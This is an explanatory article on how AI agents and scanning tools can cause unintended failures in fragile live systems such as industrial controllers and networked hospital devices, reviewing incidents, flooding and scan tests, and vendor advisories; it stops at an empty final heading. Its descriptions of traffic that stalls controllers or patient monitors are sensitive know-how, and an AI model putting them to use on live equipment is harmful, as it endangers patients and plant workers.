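# How AI agents can avoid side effects in fragile live systems

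## Control systems, hospital devices and what counts as a side effect

In artificial intelligence research, a side effect is a change that an agent causes but that its task did not require. Side effects matter most on live systems, which are systems in real use rather than test copies, such as a plant, a hospital ward or a production database. Some live systems are also fragile, meaning that ordinary, permitted actions can make them fail. A few have failed after only a request for information. Engineers ran into this problem with human testers and simple scanning software long before anyone gave language models tools.

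*Penetration Testing of Industrial Control Systems* (Duggan, 2005), a report from Sandia National Laboratories, describes three cases. In one, somebody ran a ping sweep on an active network that controlled 9-foot robot arms. A ping sweep sends a short message to each address on a network to find out which ones answer. The controller of one arm had been in standby mode, but the arm became active and swung round about 180 degrees. A person in the room was luckily out of its reach.

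Another ping sweep, done as part of an inventory at an integrated circuit plant, caused a system that controlled production to hang. The plant lost $50,000 worth of wafers, the silicon discs used to make the circuits. In the remaining case, a gas utility hired consultants to run a penetration test, an authorized simulated attack, on its corporate network. The consultants strayed into a part of the network connected directly to the control system. Their test locked up that system, and the utility could not send gas through its pipelines for four hours.

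Duggan doesn't name the companies or give dates. RISI, an online database of industrial incidents, dates both ping sweeps to 1998 and the gas utility incident to 2002, and lists the country as unknown for all three. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, repeats the three accounts in its 2023 guide to securing control systems, but it takes them from Duggan and so doesn't independently confirm them. Three anecdotes are too few to show how often scanning does damage, but they are specific enough to test definitions of a side effect.

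### What control systems do

Operational technology (OT) means computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment. An industrial control system (ICS) is OT that runs an industrial process, and it consists of controllers, the networks between them and the screens that operators use. Programmable logic controllers (PLCs) handle much of the control. A PLC is a small industrial computer that repeatedly reads its sensors, runs a program and sets its outputs. The time one round takes is its cycle time.

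Suppose a PLC keeps a water tank at a constant level. A sensor measures the level, and the PLC compares the reading with a target value (the set point) and opens or closes a valve to reduce the difference. If the PLC hangs, the valve stays where the last command left it or moves to whatever position the designers chose for a fault, and the level drifts until somebody notices. Control loops like this run continuously, and NIST puts their cycle times anywhere from milliseconds to minutes.

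Operators use a screen, called a human-machine interface, to see the current state and history of the process, change set points and adjust the controllers. The control network carries readings in one direction and commands in the other. In one of NIST's example layouts, a control center polls its field devices at fixed intervals, such as every 5 or 60 seconds, and sends new set points as needed. Smaller installations built around PLCs often have no central server or operator screen. They run with very little human involvement, so a fault may go unseen for some time.

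Operational technology (OT) has different priorities from office computing. Offices put the confidentiality and integrity of data first and can usually tolerate a delay or a restart. For OT, NIST puts human safety first and protection of the process next, and warns that even momentary downtime may be unacceptable. A control network rarely needs to move much data, but the data has to arrive when the process needs it. Restarting a frozen machine, the usual fix in an office, may stop production. Priorities vary somewhat between industries. *Safe Active Scanning for Energy Delivery Systems* (Helms, Salazar and colleagues, 2017) puts availability and timing first for the power sector, because supply has to meet demand at every moment.

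Control equipment also stays in service much longer. NIST gives the typical life of an office component as three to five years, and that of OT as 10 to 15 years, sometimes more. Vendors have often developed OT for one specific use. Often only one vendor can service the equipment, and a customer who installs another company's security software may lose that support. Updates are slow because both the vendor and the plant must test a change before installing it, the plant must schedule an outage days or weeks ahead, and some systems need revalidation afterwards. Many systems run operating systems that no longer receive patches. By comparison, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) advises healthcare organizations to patch their servers and applications at least monthly.

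Plants have good reasons to be careful about updating old controllers. NIST describes a fire at NASA that followed a security patch. The patch and its reboot disrupted a component that controlled a large engineering oven, and the fire destroyed spacecraft hardware. The reboot had also kept the alarm from activating, so 3.5 hours passed before anyone discovered the fire. In 2008 an update to a single computer forced the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia into a 48-hour emergency shutdown. When the computer rebooted, it reset data on the control system, and the safety systems registered the missing data as a drop in cooling water and automatically shut the plant down. An operator who leaves an old controller alone may therefore be making a reasonable choice. But that choice keeps machines in service whose processors, as Duggan notes, are generations out of date and easy to overtax, and they run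 network software whose errors may never surface in regular use.

### Hospital equipment

Networked hospital devices share most of these traits. The FBI's *Unpatched and Outdated Medical Devices Provide Cyber Attack Opportunities* (2022) reports that medical device hardware often stays active for 10 to 30 years, but its software may last only a couple of months, depending on the manufacturer. Some designers gave little thought to security because they presumed that nothing hostile would reach the device. The same presumption shaped industrial networks, which historically had no connection to the internet. Customized software also needs special patching procedures, which delay patches. MITRE's *Managing Legacy Medical Device Cybersecurity Risks* (2023), a white paper for the US Food and Drug Administration, concludes that patching and updating probably cannot reduce the risks of these older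 devices enough.

Hospitals also have a great many medical devices. Asimily's *Medical Device Security for 405(d) HICP Cybersecurity Framework Compliance*, a page from a security vendor, repeats an estimate from federal guidance of 5 to 14 devices per bed. Like industrial controllers, these devices act on the physical world, but the process they control is a patient's treatment. Interrupting an infusion pump can therefore disrupt care more directly than interrupting the computer at the reception desk, even if both look like ordinary addresses on the same network.

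The FBI cites a security firm's finding that 53% of connected medical and other "internet of things" devices in hospitals had known critical vulnerabilities as of January 2022. This often-quoted figure measures exposure to attack and should not be used as a rate of accidental failure. A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker could exploit, which is different from a tendency to fail under ordinary traffic. A device can have either problem without the other, though old software and missing patches make both more likely.

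### Scanning and monitoring

Anyone who wants to protect a network first has to know what is on it, and in an office the usual way to find out is to scan. Helms and colleagues distinguish three steps, which many tools combine:

- A ping sweep finds out which addresses on a network belong to live devices.
- A port scan finds out which services a device offers, by checking which of its ports (numbered entry points for network traffic) are open.
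- A vulnerability scan looks for known weaknesses in the devices and services on the network.

A vulnerability scanner can query open ports from outside, or it can log in and list the installed software. HHS considers logging in much more accurate.

Active scanning means sending traffic to devices and learning about them from their replies. Passive monitoring uses only traffic and records that already exist. Duggan's preferred methods for control networks all keep test traffic off the operational system. Helms and colleagues still consider it a real loss when power companies refuse to scan actively, because passive monitoring misses silent devices, which may well include unauthorized ones.

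None of these scans contains an instruction to move an arm, stop a production line or close a pipeline. The Sandia cases fit poorly with the usual description of a scan as an operation that reads and does not write. A definition of side effects based only on what an action was supposed to do would miss all of these cases.

### Side effects, impact, fragility and reversibility

The impact of an action is how much it changes the world, including the changes somebody wanted. A side effect is any change that the task did not require, even a harmless one such as the line a ping leaves in a log file. The side effects worth preventing are those that the people responsible for the system, or the people who depend on it, would have objected to.

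Several other kinds of harm can be mistaken for side effects. One is an attack, in which the harm is the purpose. NIST's guide includes the case of a man in Australia who, after the local government rejected his job application in 2000, reportedly broke into the controls of a sewage system by radio as many as 46 times and deliberately released about 264,000 gallons of raw sewage. NIST classifies the Sandia incidents, by contrast, as accidental and non-malicious.

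Failing at the task itself is different from causing a side effect. NIST gives the example of an operator who, when changing a set point, types 100 instead of 10. The consequences could be worse than anything in Duggan's report, but the remedy is to do the task correctly, whereas someone can complete an inventory perfectly and still ruin the wafers. Harm that the task requires is also a separate case. A technician may have to halt the line to replace a controller, and whoever orders the job should weigh the lost production beforehand.

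The word "required" in the definition is difficult to apply. If the task is to list the devices on a network, a ping sweep is only one way to do it, so the traffic isn't required and is itself a side effect. If the task is to ping every address, the traffic is required and only its consequences are side effects. People seldom state tasks precisely enough to decide between these readings. It is usually more useful to ask whether the person who set the task would have accepted the change as part of it, but answering that takes knowledge of the plant that whoever is doing the task may not have.

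A fragile system is one that ordinary, permitted actions can cause to fail. Whether a system is fragile therefore depends on which actions are considered. A controller may run for fifteen years on the traffic of its own control network, then fail the first time it receives a network scan that an office printer would handle without trouble.

An action is reversible if someone is available who can undo its effects in time and without unacceptable expense or harm. A backup is of little use if restoring it takes a day and the process can wait only a minute, or if the only person who knows how to restore it is unavailable.

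### The three incidents under these definitions

All three incidents are side effects on this account. The robot arm is the purest example because, as far as Duggan reports, it did no damage. The arm moved when the sweep did not require it to, and the person in the room escaped injury only because of where they were. The motion was reversible in the narrow sense that somebody could swing the arm back, but that would not have undone an injury if the arm had struck the person. An estimate of reversibility therefore has to cover what could have happened as well as what did.

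At the chip plant, a restart may well have fixed the hung system, but nothing could restore the wafers. In control systems, the product is commonly lost even though the computer recovers, so anyone who checks only whether the computer is running again will wrongly judge the action reversible. Both sweeps also fit the definition of fragility well, at least if the people who ran them had permission. Duggan's wording suggests that they did for the inventory but does not state it.

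The lockup at the gas utility was plainly a side effect, since the job was to test the corporate network, not to interrupt the gas supply. But the incident is weaker evidence of fragility than the two sweeps, because a penetration test is rougher than an ordinary query, Duggan does not describe the traffic that locked up the control system, and the consultants probably did not have permission to be in that part of the network. It is better evidence of a poorly guarded boundary between two networks. The harm was only partly reversible, since the utility got its pipelines back after four hours but could not undo its customers' loss of gas during that time.

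### AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system, today usually a language model with tools, that chooses and carries out a series of actions. In the Sandia incidents, people chose a tool and pointed it at a network, whereas an agent chooses its own steps. If a user asks only for a list of devices, the agent may choose a sweep as the quickest way to get one, even though the user never considered whether the equipment could withstand it. An agent can also act fast and on many devices in parallel, which puts more load on slow equipment and leaves less time for a person to step in.

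Often the agent cannot see the equipment either. At the robot site, somebody noticed the arm move, but an agent working over a network has only the replies to go on. A controller that has just hung may send no reply, just like an unused address.

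## How a harmless query can stop a device

A device that receives a message has to accept it from the network, hold it in memory, interpret it and usually compose a reply, even if the message is only a query. An office computer has capacity to spare for this, but on an old controller or a bedside monitor, the same work can take processor time away from the main job, use up memory, or run code that nobody tested with that kind of message.

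The amount of traffic needed to stop a device varies widely. One message has stopped a controller, while other devices fail only in a flood, in which a sender transmits messages as fast as it can, usually to overwhelm the receiver. Most of the careful measurements concern floods. An ordinary scan sends each device far less traffic, so a controller that fails in a flood may still tolerate a scan.

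### Network traffic that delays the control program

Each round of a PLC's work also includes some communication. If one processor handles both the messages and the control program, each arriving message briefly interrupts it. Enough messages make the round longer, so the outputs change late. Suppose a PLC fills containers on a conveyor belt. A sensor registers that a container is full, but the valve closes only when the PLC next sets its outputs. If that round takes ten times as long as it should, the valve stays open too long and the container may overflow, even though none of the messages was a command to the valve.

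In *You Snooze, You Lose* (2018), Niedermaier, Malchow and colleagues measured this delay on 16 devices: six from Siemens, four from Wago, three from Phoenix Contact, and one each from ABB, Crouzet and Schneider Electric. Earlier flooding attacks had targeted a device's network connection, but these researchers wanted to know what happened to the physical process the device controlled. They wired the outputs to a logic analyzer, which records when electrical signals switch on and off, to see what a valve or motor would have received.

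*CoRT* (2019) describes a testbed in which a script monitored the network by pinging every device every 100 milliseconds. The researchers chose that interval as a compromise, because more frequent pings might have disturbed the devices they were measuring.

Each test began with a restart and a measurement of the device's idle cycle time. Then came ten minutes of traffic and another idle measurement. Flooding affected every device but one, and in three cases it disrupted the outputs completely. Niedermaier and colleagues sorted the responses into six classes:

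| Response of the outputs | Example | Kind of traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | A Wago controller | Flood of address lookups |
| Cycle more than 1,000 times longer | Another Wago controller | Flood of messages that need no connection |
| Cycle more than 10 times longer | A Schneider Electric controller | Flood of messages that need no connection |
| Cycle time more variable | A Siemens S7-314 | Heavy load of requests in Siemens's own protocol |
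| Cycle shorter | A Phoenix Contact controller | Heavy load of requests in a common industrial protocol |
| No measurable change | A Crouzet controller | Flooding |

At idle, many of these devices completed a cycle in a millisecond or two. With a thousandfold delay, an output that should respond almost at once responds a second or more late, which few fast machines could tolerate. A more variable cycle is less severe, but it can matter where several machines have to stay synchronized. Even a shorter cycle can cause trouble, for instance if a programmer counted cycles to measure time.

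Niedermaier and colleagues also ran three ordinary scanners, Nmap, PLCScan and RiskViz, against a single Wago controller, and found that well-known scanning tools had a measurable effect on its cycle times compared with idle. This is a much weaker result than the stoppages under flooding. The researchers had picked a controller they already knew traffic could influence, and their slides plot the cycle times over about half a minute without printing averages. The test shows that an ordinary scan can disturb a controller's timing, but we can't estimate from it how many controllers would react the same way, or tell whether the disturbance would have caused any problems in a real plant.

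Hardware can prevent most of this. Niedermaier and colleagues recommend that vendors put communication and control on separate processors, so that a busy network cannot slow the control program, or use an operating system that guarantees the program its processor time. They also mention limiting the rate of incoming data, but the limits already in the Wago controllers worked only partially.

### The vendors' replies

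Three of the researchers reported their findings to CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. CISA's *PLC Cycle Time Influences (Update A)* (2019) classifies the behavior as a vulnerability with a severity score of 7.5 out of 10 and lists products from every vendor in the study except Crouzet. The vendors disagreed about what the researchers had found.

Schneider Electric released new firmware. Phoenix Contact called it a known issue that it would not fix in old products, and said its current ones had countermeasures. Wago also said the problem was known in some devices, and advised customers to keep them on closed networks or behind a firewall and to limit traffic at the network switch. ABB denied that there was a vulnerability. It blamed the settings of the watchdog, a timer that intervenes when a program doesn't finish its cycle in time. The testers had left those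 settings at the factory defaults. Siemens investigated and concluded that the report "does not demonstrate a valid vulnerability for Siemens PLCs."

CISA does not give Siemens's reasons, so the company may have disputed the measurements or only the label. In either case, the disagreement is about how much a PLC may slow down under heavy traffic before the delay counts as a fault, and who should keep such traffic away from it. Niedermaier and colleagues judged the devices by their effect on the process, and noted that many vendors did not see the behavior as a security problem.

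Industry certificates help explain how both sides could disagree about the same device. All three Siemens models on CISA's list had passed level 2 of the Achilles certification, a commercial robustness test. The researchers say this test has the controller switch an output on and off once a second and allows the timing to be off by 4 percent, or 40 milliseconds. A controller that repeats its program every millisecond could fall dozens of cycles behind and still pass. Another certificate, ISASecure EDSA, requires a device to keep its essential services running under high load but allows it to stop communicating.

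A later advisory counts somewhat against Siemens. CISA's *Siemens SIMATIC S7-300 CPUs and SINUMERIK Controller over Profinet (Update A)* (2020) describes a flaw that could use up a controller's resources and put it into a defect mode, and the S7-314 belongs to the same product family. But a controller that stops working is more clearly faulty than one that runs late, so the advisory doesn't settle the argument about timing. Someone who wants to scan a working plant doesn't need to settle it, because a valve that moves late does the same damage whether or not the vendor calls the delay a vulnerability.

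### A single message that the software cannot handle

Some failures do not depend on the volume of traffic. Rapid7's *How I Shut Down a (Test) Factory* (2019) describes how a researcher at the security company accidentally stopped programmable logic controllers (PLCs) with one message. The researcher had set up used Beckhoff PLCs on a small test bench and wanted to write a scanner for Profinet, a family of protocols for industrial networks. Profinet has a discovery query that engineers routinely use when setting up a plant to identify every device on a network segment.

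The researcher wrote a short script to send that query and put a provisional value in one field whose purpose they did not yet understand. No reply came. Then the researcher noticed that some lights on the test bench had stopped blinking, because the PLC program that switched them on and off was no longer running. The engineering software had also lost its connection to all the Beckhoff controllers.

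The controllers' software used the field in a calculation without checking its value, and the resulting error crashed the whole runtime, the software that executes the control program. The runtime restarted by itself, but the control program did not, and the researcher had to switch the controllers back into running mode by hand. Rapid7 notes that other configurations might restart automatically. The engineering software had been sending nearly the same query without trouble because it always filled in a value that did not cause the error.

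The query went to every device at once, so a single message could stop all the vulnerable controllers on the local network segment, though it could not travel beyond it. The flaw affected only controllers configured to use Profinet, and Beckhoff fixed it soon after the report. But the researcher's mistake is easy to repeat. An AI agent that writes its own discovery script from a partial understanding of a protocol may well fill in values that no engineering tool has ever sent.

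Government advisories describe similar weaknesses in other equipment. According to CISA's *Dräger Infinity Delta*, a malformed message can make several of Dräger's patient monitors reboot. Repeated messages eventually make a monitor fall back to its default configuration and lose its network connection. CISA's *Rockwell Automation CompactLogix 5370 (Update A)* (2019) warns that an attacker could put that industrial controller into a "major non-recoverable faulted state." Both advisories concern attackers who craft such messages, but some scanners also send deliberately odd messages to identify a device's operating system from its replies. Neither advisory reports that a scan has triggered the fault.

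### Connections that never finish

Many network services require a handshake before any data can flow. The caller asks to open a connection, the device accepts, and the caller confirms. After accepting, the device sets aside some memory and waits for the confirmation. If it never comes, the connection stays half open until it times out. A small device has memory for only a limited number of half-open connections, and once that memory is full, it can no longer respond to any requests, including those from the operator's screen.

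Niedermaier and colleagues used floods of such opening requests to compare their 16 devices. According to Herres (2020), in *Testing vulnerabilities in programmable logic controllers*, the floods slowed six PLCs and put three more out of operation. The researchers counted a PLC as out of operation if its cycle was at least ten times longer than normal. Because the floods affected the control program, memory was probably not the only resource that ran short, as handling the requests also takes processor time.

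Some PLCs withstood the fastest flood but slowed down at lower rates, so an engineer cannot assume that a device that survived a severe test will also survive a milder one. Herres does not explain this result. A very fast flood may trigger some protection, or overwhelm the network hardware so thoroughly that few messages reach the processor.

In a half-open scan, the scanner requests a connection, notes whether the device accepts, and then breaks off without completing the handshake. This is quick and uses little traffic. Rapid7's *Medical Device Security, Part 3* describes a hospital security team that ran such a scan on an infusion pump in a test environment. The pump's management service stopped responding, and the team had to switch the pump off and on again. Slowing the scan did not help. When the team let the scanner complete each connection, the pump responded normally and the scan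 found four working services.

The hospital in this story is fictional. Rapid7's author calls the story "based in reality", drawn from the profiles of existing pumps and hospital environments the author had worked in, but admits to embellishing it. It is therefore an experienced practitioner's illustration, not a record of an incident. It is still plausible that completing a connection, though it takes more messages than breaking it off, is safer for a device whose programmers expected every client to finish.

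CISA's *Philips IntelliVue Information Center iX (Update B)* (2018) describes a real case of resource exhaustion in a central station from which staff watch many patients' monitors in real time. Repeated initial requests could use up the system's resources until its operating system stopped responding. The requests used a protocol without a handshake, so half-open connections were not the cause, but the effect was much the same. A user of the system, not a security researcher, reported the problem to Philips. This suggests that somebody may have run into it at work, although CISA describes it only as something an attacker could do.

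### Queries that act as commands

A device acts on the format of a message, whatever the sender intended. In many industrial protocols, the same kind of message can carry a query or a command. Engineers use Profinet's discovery protocol, for example, both to find devices and to assign them names and network addresses. A bug in a script, or a wrong guess about what a field means, could turn a search for devices into a command that changes a controller's address. Other devices that communicate with the controller could then no longer find it.

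Hospital equipment has settings that matter more than an address. The US National Vulnerability Database entry *CVE-2022-4992* describes a weakness in some Dräger patient monitors that lets an attacker change alarm states and alarm limits by forging or altering network messages. A nurse might then get no alarm when a patient's heart rate fell. Here too, the danger comes from an attacker who knows which messages to send, and a scanner would be very unlikely to send one by chance.

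There is little direct evidence that a device has ever mistaken a harmless query for a command. The obvious candidate is the robot arm that swung after a ping sweep, but Duggan does not explain why it moved. The controller may have misread the ping, or it may have crashed and moved the arm as it recovered. A crash or some other fault is at least as likely as a misreading, because a ping contains nothing that resembles a movement instruction.

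A tool can also change data when the person running it expects it only to read. Many virus scanners, for example, delete or quarantine files they flag as harmful. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Merge Eye Station and Merge Eye Care PACS* (2017) concerns software for storing pictures of patients' eyes. According to the manufacturer, Merge Healthcare, an antivirus program might misidentify a newly captured image as an unwanted file and permanently delete it. As many as 1,627 sites had the affected versions. The deletion would come from the antivirus program rather than a fault in the device. The patient might then have to return for another picture, which could not replace the first if the eye's condition had changed.

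### Overloaded computers and links

A query can overload a shared network even when every device handles its own messages correctly. If the query goes to every device, hundreds of replies can come back at once and compete with the readings and commands that keep the process running. To prevent this, Profinet lets the sender of a discovery query have devices spread their replies over as much as 64 seconds.

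Patient monitors have failed because of congestion on the network they share. GE Healthcare warned in its *Urgent Field Safety Notice* (2018) that several of its monitors might restart together, "as designed," if their network stayed overloaded for a prolonged time. They could not finish restarting until somebody fixed the network. Meanwhile, the central station would show that it had lost contact, and the bedside screens would show only that they were restarting. GE warned that staff might be slow to notice a life-threatening change in a patient, but it knew of no injuries.

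Unplugging the network cable at the bedside let the monitor track its own patient again, so the part that measured the patient still worked, and the load on the network had been stopping it. GE attributed the overload to badly configured networks, and its notice doesn't mention scanning. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall PROCARE B20 Patient Monitor* (2018), which covers 28,004 monitors from one of the affected model lines, lists the cause as "software design." The PLC case involved a similar disagreement, with the vendor blaming the product's surroundings and someone else blaming the product.

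The shared resource can also be a single computer. On February 8, 2016, doctors at a US hospital were performing a cardiac catheterization, in which they pass a thin tube through a blood vessel to the heart. A system called Merge Hemo recorded the patient's measurements and displayed them on a PC. The screen went black mid-procedure, and the patient stayed under sedation for about five minutes while staff restarted the application. The doctors then completed the procedure successfully.

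The PC's antivirus software caused the crash. Softpedia's *Medical Equipment Crashes During Heart Procedure Because of Antivirus Scan* explains that the software ran a scan every hour, and one scan blocked the application's access to the data arriving from the patient, which made it crash. Alder (2016), in *Anti-Malware Scan Stops Cardiac Catheterization Procedure*, adds that the hospital had set the software to scan all files, including medical images and patient data, against Merge's advice. The scan involved no network query, but it was a routine, permitted check that interrupted a live system because it needed the same files at the same time.

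Press accounts differ on who established this. Alder and IBTimes UK's *Heart surgery patient left at risk after computers crash during operation* both credit an investigation by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). But Softpedia reports that Merge investigated and filed the adverse event report, as manufacturers must, and that the FDA published it. The finding that the customer misconfigured the software therefore comes from the company that gains most from it. The basic facts are probably right, since Merge had little reason to invent a failure of its own product. Its explanation doesn't settle whether the application should have crashed when it briefly lost access to a file.

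Rapid7's semi-fictional infusion pump shows how load can build up within a single scan. The team's vulnerability scanner normally ran ten checks at once. At that setting, every service on the pump stopped responding, but at a slightly different point in each scan, so no single check was the cause. The pump survived when the scanner ran one check at a time. The team found that problems began at around seven simultaneous checks, and settled on five. These numbers apply only to this device, and other pumps might tolerate far fewer checks or far more.

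Whether such a crash affects the patient depends on how the designers divided the device's functions. In its coverage of security flaws in Smiths Medical's Medfusion pumps, RAPS (2017), the news service of a society for regulatory professionals, reported that one type of crash would not affect the pump's therapeutic function. A pump like that could lose its network services and still deliver the drug. But if staff disconnected it from the network, they would have to update its drug library (the stored list of drugs and dose limits) by hand.

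Most of the evidence on hospital devices comes from manufacturers' notices and reports, or from advisories about what an attacker could do. None of the CISA medical device advisories discussed here records a failure during an ordinary scan. Such failures may be rare, or people may not recognize them. In Rapid7's story, staff had plugged some pumps into the wrong network sockets, where the security team's regular scans had probably been knocking them offline for some time. The nurses thought the pumps were a bit flaky, used them without the network, and didn't report the problem.

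## How often scanning has caused failures in tests

Incident reports list the devices that failed but not those that handled the same traffic without trouble, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate. That requires tests in which someone scans a known set of devices and records what happens to each. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, ran one set of these tests and three US national laboratories ran another, with very different failure rates.

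### CERN's test stand

CERN uses industrial controllers for its accelerators and for services such as cooling, ventilation and electricity. By 2005 its staff were testing how well such devices stood up to security tools. *(No) Security in Automation!?* (Lüders, 2008) covers more than thirty programmable logic controllers (PLCs) and power supplies from seven manufacturers, and *Control Systems Under Attack !?* (Lüders, 2007) gives the exact number as 31. The staff ran 53 tests in total because they tested some devices with different versions of their firmware (the built-in software).

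The tests used two programs, Nessus and Netwox. Nessus is a vulnerability scanner that is common in offices and runs about 10,000 checks. Netwox carried out a denial-of-service attack, which is meant to overwhelm a device until it can no longer respond.

In 17% of the 53 Nessus tests (about nine), the device crashed during the scan. In another 15%, the scan finished but found serious security holes, such as file access without a password, and in the remaining 68% it found only minor problems. After the denial-of-service attack, 25% of the devices (about 13) no longer answered a ping, and the staff had to switch them off and on again.

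Only the nine crashes are useful evidence about scanning. The devices with security holes kept running, so they don't belong in a failure rate, and a denial-of-service attack is much harsher than a scan. The 17% is also a share of tests rather than devices, so a PLC that crashed with both its old and new firmware would count twice.

The 2007 slides show earlier results, from 2005, in which 21% of the devices crashed under Nessus. Newer firmware often did better, but Lüders points out that operators can't always install it on a system in production. According to Lüders (2007), in *(CS)2 in Industry*, manufacturers acknowledged the findings only after a lot of persuasion, though some then began to run vulnerability scans themselves.

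All 31 devices were idle during the main tests. CERN also tested PLCs that were continuously exchanging data, as they would in production, and found them much more likely to lose communication. Lüders gives no percentage for these PLCs. Live systems are almost never idle, so 17% may well be too low for a working plant with equipment of that period.

### The Livermore-led study

Helms and colleagues set out to learn why active scanning had such a bad name among power companies. They tested 38 devices at three US national laboratories: Lawrence Livermore, Pacific Northwest and Idaho. (The counts for the separate laboratories add up to 39, but the study gives 38 throughout, and the difference hardly affects the rate.)

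The mild scans, which two utilities already ran on their working systems, looked for open ports and sent a few common requests. The aggressive scans tried to identify the service behind each port, sometimes by guessing which messages it would understand. They also tried to work out each device's operating system from its replies to unusual messages. Some also covered far more ports at high speed. The staff checked the devices before, during and after each scan.

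Only one device failed, a protective relay, which disconnects part of the electricity grid when it detects a fault. During an aggressive scan of the whole test network at Pacific Northwest, the relay stopped communicating over the network until someone restarted it. It failed again when the staff repeated the tests with the devices working together in a simulated grid. No device failed under the mild scans.

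The researchers then tried to find out what had stopped the relay, and got inconsistent results. In one test they scanned it 50 times and it locked up, but it did not when they repeated the test with 71 scans. Another type of scan stopped the relay almost at once on the first attempt, then had no effect in 16 more attempts. They eventually found a sequence of two scans that reliably caused the failure, but did not learn why. The relay's operating system was a possible cause, but two much older devices with the same operating system had no trouble.

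Someone who had scanned this relay dozens of times without incident would probably have concluded, wrongly, that it was safe to scan. An AI agent that relied on its own record of successful scans would make the same mistake.

The severity of the failure is debatable. The researchers rated it as medium impact because a restart fixed it and it did no permanent damage. Yet their definition of high impact includes any case in which a service on the device stops responding, which seems to describe the relay fairly well. Livermore could have simulated the effect of such a failure on a larger grid, but it planned to do so only if its own devices failed, and none did. The researchers therefore say it is unclear whether losing the relay would have affected the power supply.

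### Why the two rates differ

One failure in 38 devices is 2.6%, far below CERN's 17%. Chance could explain some of the gap, but three differences between the studies are likelier reasons. CERN tested equipment that was on the market by the mid-2000s. Most of the devices in the later study were only a few years old in 2017, by which time manufacturers had had a decade to fix the kind of faults CERN found. CERN also used Nessus, which tries thousands of known weaknesses, some of which can crash a device that has them, whereas even the aggressive scans in the later study mostly tried to identify devices and services. Finally, CERN tested mainly PLCs, while the US laboratories tested many relays and meters from the power industry.

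Each number applies only to the devices and scans tested, so neither is a general failure rate for scanning. An engineer would have to judge which of the two tests more closely resembles the plant in question.

### What one failure in 38 can tell a plant

One failure in a sample of 38 gives only a rough estimate of the true rate, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1% to 14%. A true rate above 14% would very rarely produce so few failures, and a rate below 0.1% would very rarely produce any.

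If a plant has 200 devices and each one fails independently with a probability of 1 in 38 (2.6%), about five will fail on average. The chance that all 200 survive is (37/38)^200, or about 0.5%, so even a low failure rate per device makes at least one failure almost certain across a large plant. About 28 devices would fail on average if the true rate were at the top of the interval, and most likely none would if it were at the bottom.

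This calculation depends on two assumptions, and both are doubtful. The first is independence. Plants often buy many copies of one model, and copies with the same firmware share the same faults. Imagine instead that 2.6% of models are fragile, and that a scan stops every copy of a fragile model:

| What the plant's 200 devices are | Average number of failures | Chance that none fail |
|---|---|---|
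| 200 unrelated devices | About 5 | 0.5% |
| 10 models, with 20 copies of each | About 5 | 77% |
| 200 copies of one model | About 5 | 97% |

The rows have the same average but different risks. A plant with ten models will probably get through the scan unharmed. If it doesn't, it will lose at least 20 devices at once, perhaps including the spare meant to take over from a failed one. Real plants fall between the extremes in the table, partly because failures can be as erratic as the relay's. In Rapid7's test, a single query stopped every Beckhoff controller that had the flaw, which is close to the last row.

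Some evidence suggests that failures cluster by device type. runZero, which sells a scanner for industrial networks, acknowledges in *Active scanning vs passive discovery* that a handful of devices become unstable under even the most regular scan traffic. It lists the converters that connect older serial equipment to a modern network among the worst. A plant with many such converters could have a much higher failure rate than one with none.

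The other assumption is that the 38 devices are a fair sample of what plants use, but the laboratories did not choose them to be representative. Only three counted as legacy equipment, with designs going back as far as the 1980s, and all three survived. The nine devices for gas and oil infrastructure were all bought in 2016. Plants keep equipment so long that the average device in use is probably much older.

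The tests may also have missed some disturbances. For the legacy and gas devices, the staff checked that the device still answered pings, that its front panel worked and that its event log looked normal. They did not check its measurements or outputs, so they could have missed a scan that only slowed the control program, as Niedermaier and colleagues observed on a Wago controller.

Most of the devices also didn't carry a realistic load. Helms and colleagues acknowledge that the equipment at Idaho was far from fully used and that scanning might do harm if it were. To address this, they ran traffic typical of a busy substation at Livermore. Nothing failed, but they had only eight devices there, all fairly modern and from one vendor. The Livermore result hardly outweighs CERN's finding that busy PLCs failed more often.

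But the rate for mild scans may be well below 2.6%, because the relay failed under a scan that a careful engineer would not run on a working grid. On the other hand, the figure is the share of devices that failed at some point in a series of tests, not the share that fail over a set period. A plant that scans every week gives an erratic device many more chances to fail.

### Where the warnings came from

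Before testing, Helms and colleagues searched for published reports of problems caused by active scanning. Most of the papers they found cited Duggan's 2005 Sandia report, which describes three incidents. The only other source with details about those incidents was the RISI database. NIST, the US Departments of Homeland Security and Energy, the National Security Agency and the SANS Institute, a security training organization, had all warned about active scanning and recommended limiting it to systems outside production.

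Much of the evidence behind the five warnings probably came from the same three incidents, involving one robot arm, one batch of wafers and one gas utility, so an engineer who read all five could easily have mistaken them for independent findings. The reported results of CERN's 2005 tests have also grown over time. According to a recent article in CERN's *Computer Security* series, the tests "revealed hundreds of devices" that ignored basic security principles, but the slides from the time list 31.

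Helms and colleagues also interviewed two power companies, both of which routinely scanned their own systems. Both had run into some problems, but the researchers thought none were serious enough to make scanning unsafe. The study concludes that active scanning "does not deserve the extremely negative reputation it has acquired," and suggests treating a failure under scanning as a weakness of the device, since an attacker would probably scan it too.

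The study is right about the warnings, which repeat three anecdotes that never showed that scanning usually does damage. But its summary also says that scanning probably won't make energy systems less safe or less resilient. One failure in 38 is weak support for that, especially when the failed device exists to protect the grid and nobody tested what its loss would do. The two companies that scan routinely are also weak evidence, because a company that had suffered a bad failure would probably have stopped.

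Some of the evidence of harm comes from outside Sandia. CERN crashed its own devices, and at least one later failure happened in a real factory. *Active Network Scan Cybersecurity*, from the network equipment company Belden, describes a scan for a large car manufacturer, run while the production line was down for maintenance. *Active Network Scanning in OT Environments*, another version of the same account, says the team had designed the scan to be slow and gentle and expected it to affect the network no more than "a light breeze." Soon afterwards, a drive controlling a motor's speed shut itself off. The failure could have stopped production if the line had been running. The drive's manufacturer later fixed the fault.

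This is one more anecdote, and it comes from a company that sells a service, but the company has little to gain by inventing a failure of its own scan. Other plants may have had similar failures without reporting them, since a manufacturer that stops its own line has no obvious reason to tell outsiders. Neither the small number of published incidents nor the large number of warnings is good evidence of how often scans cause failures.

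### More recent tests

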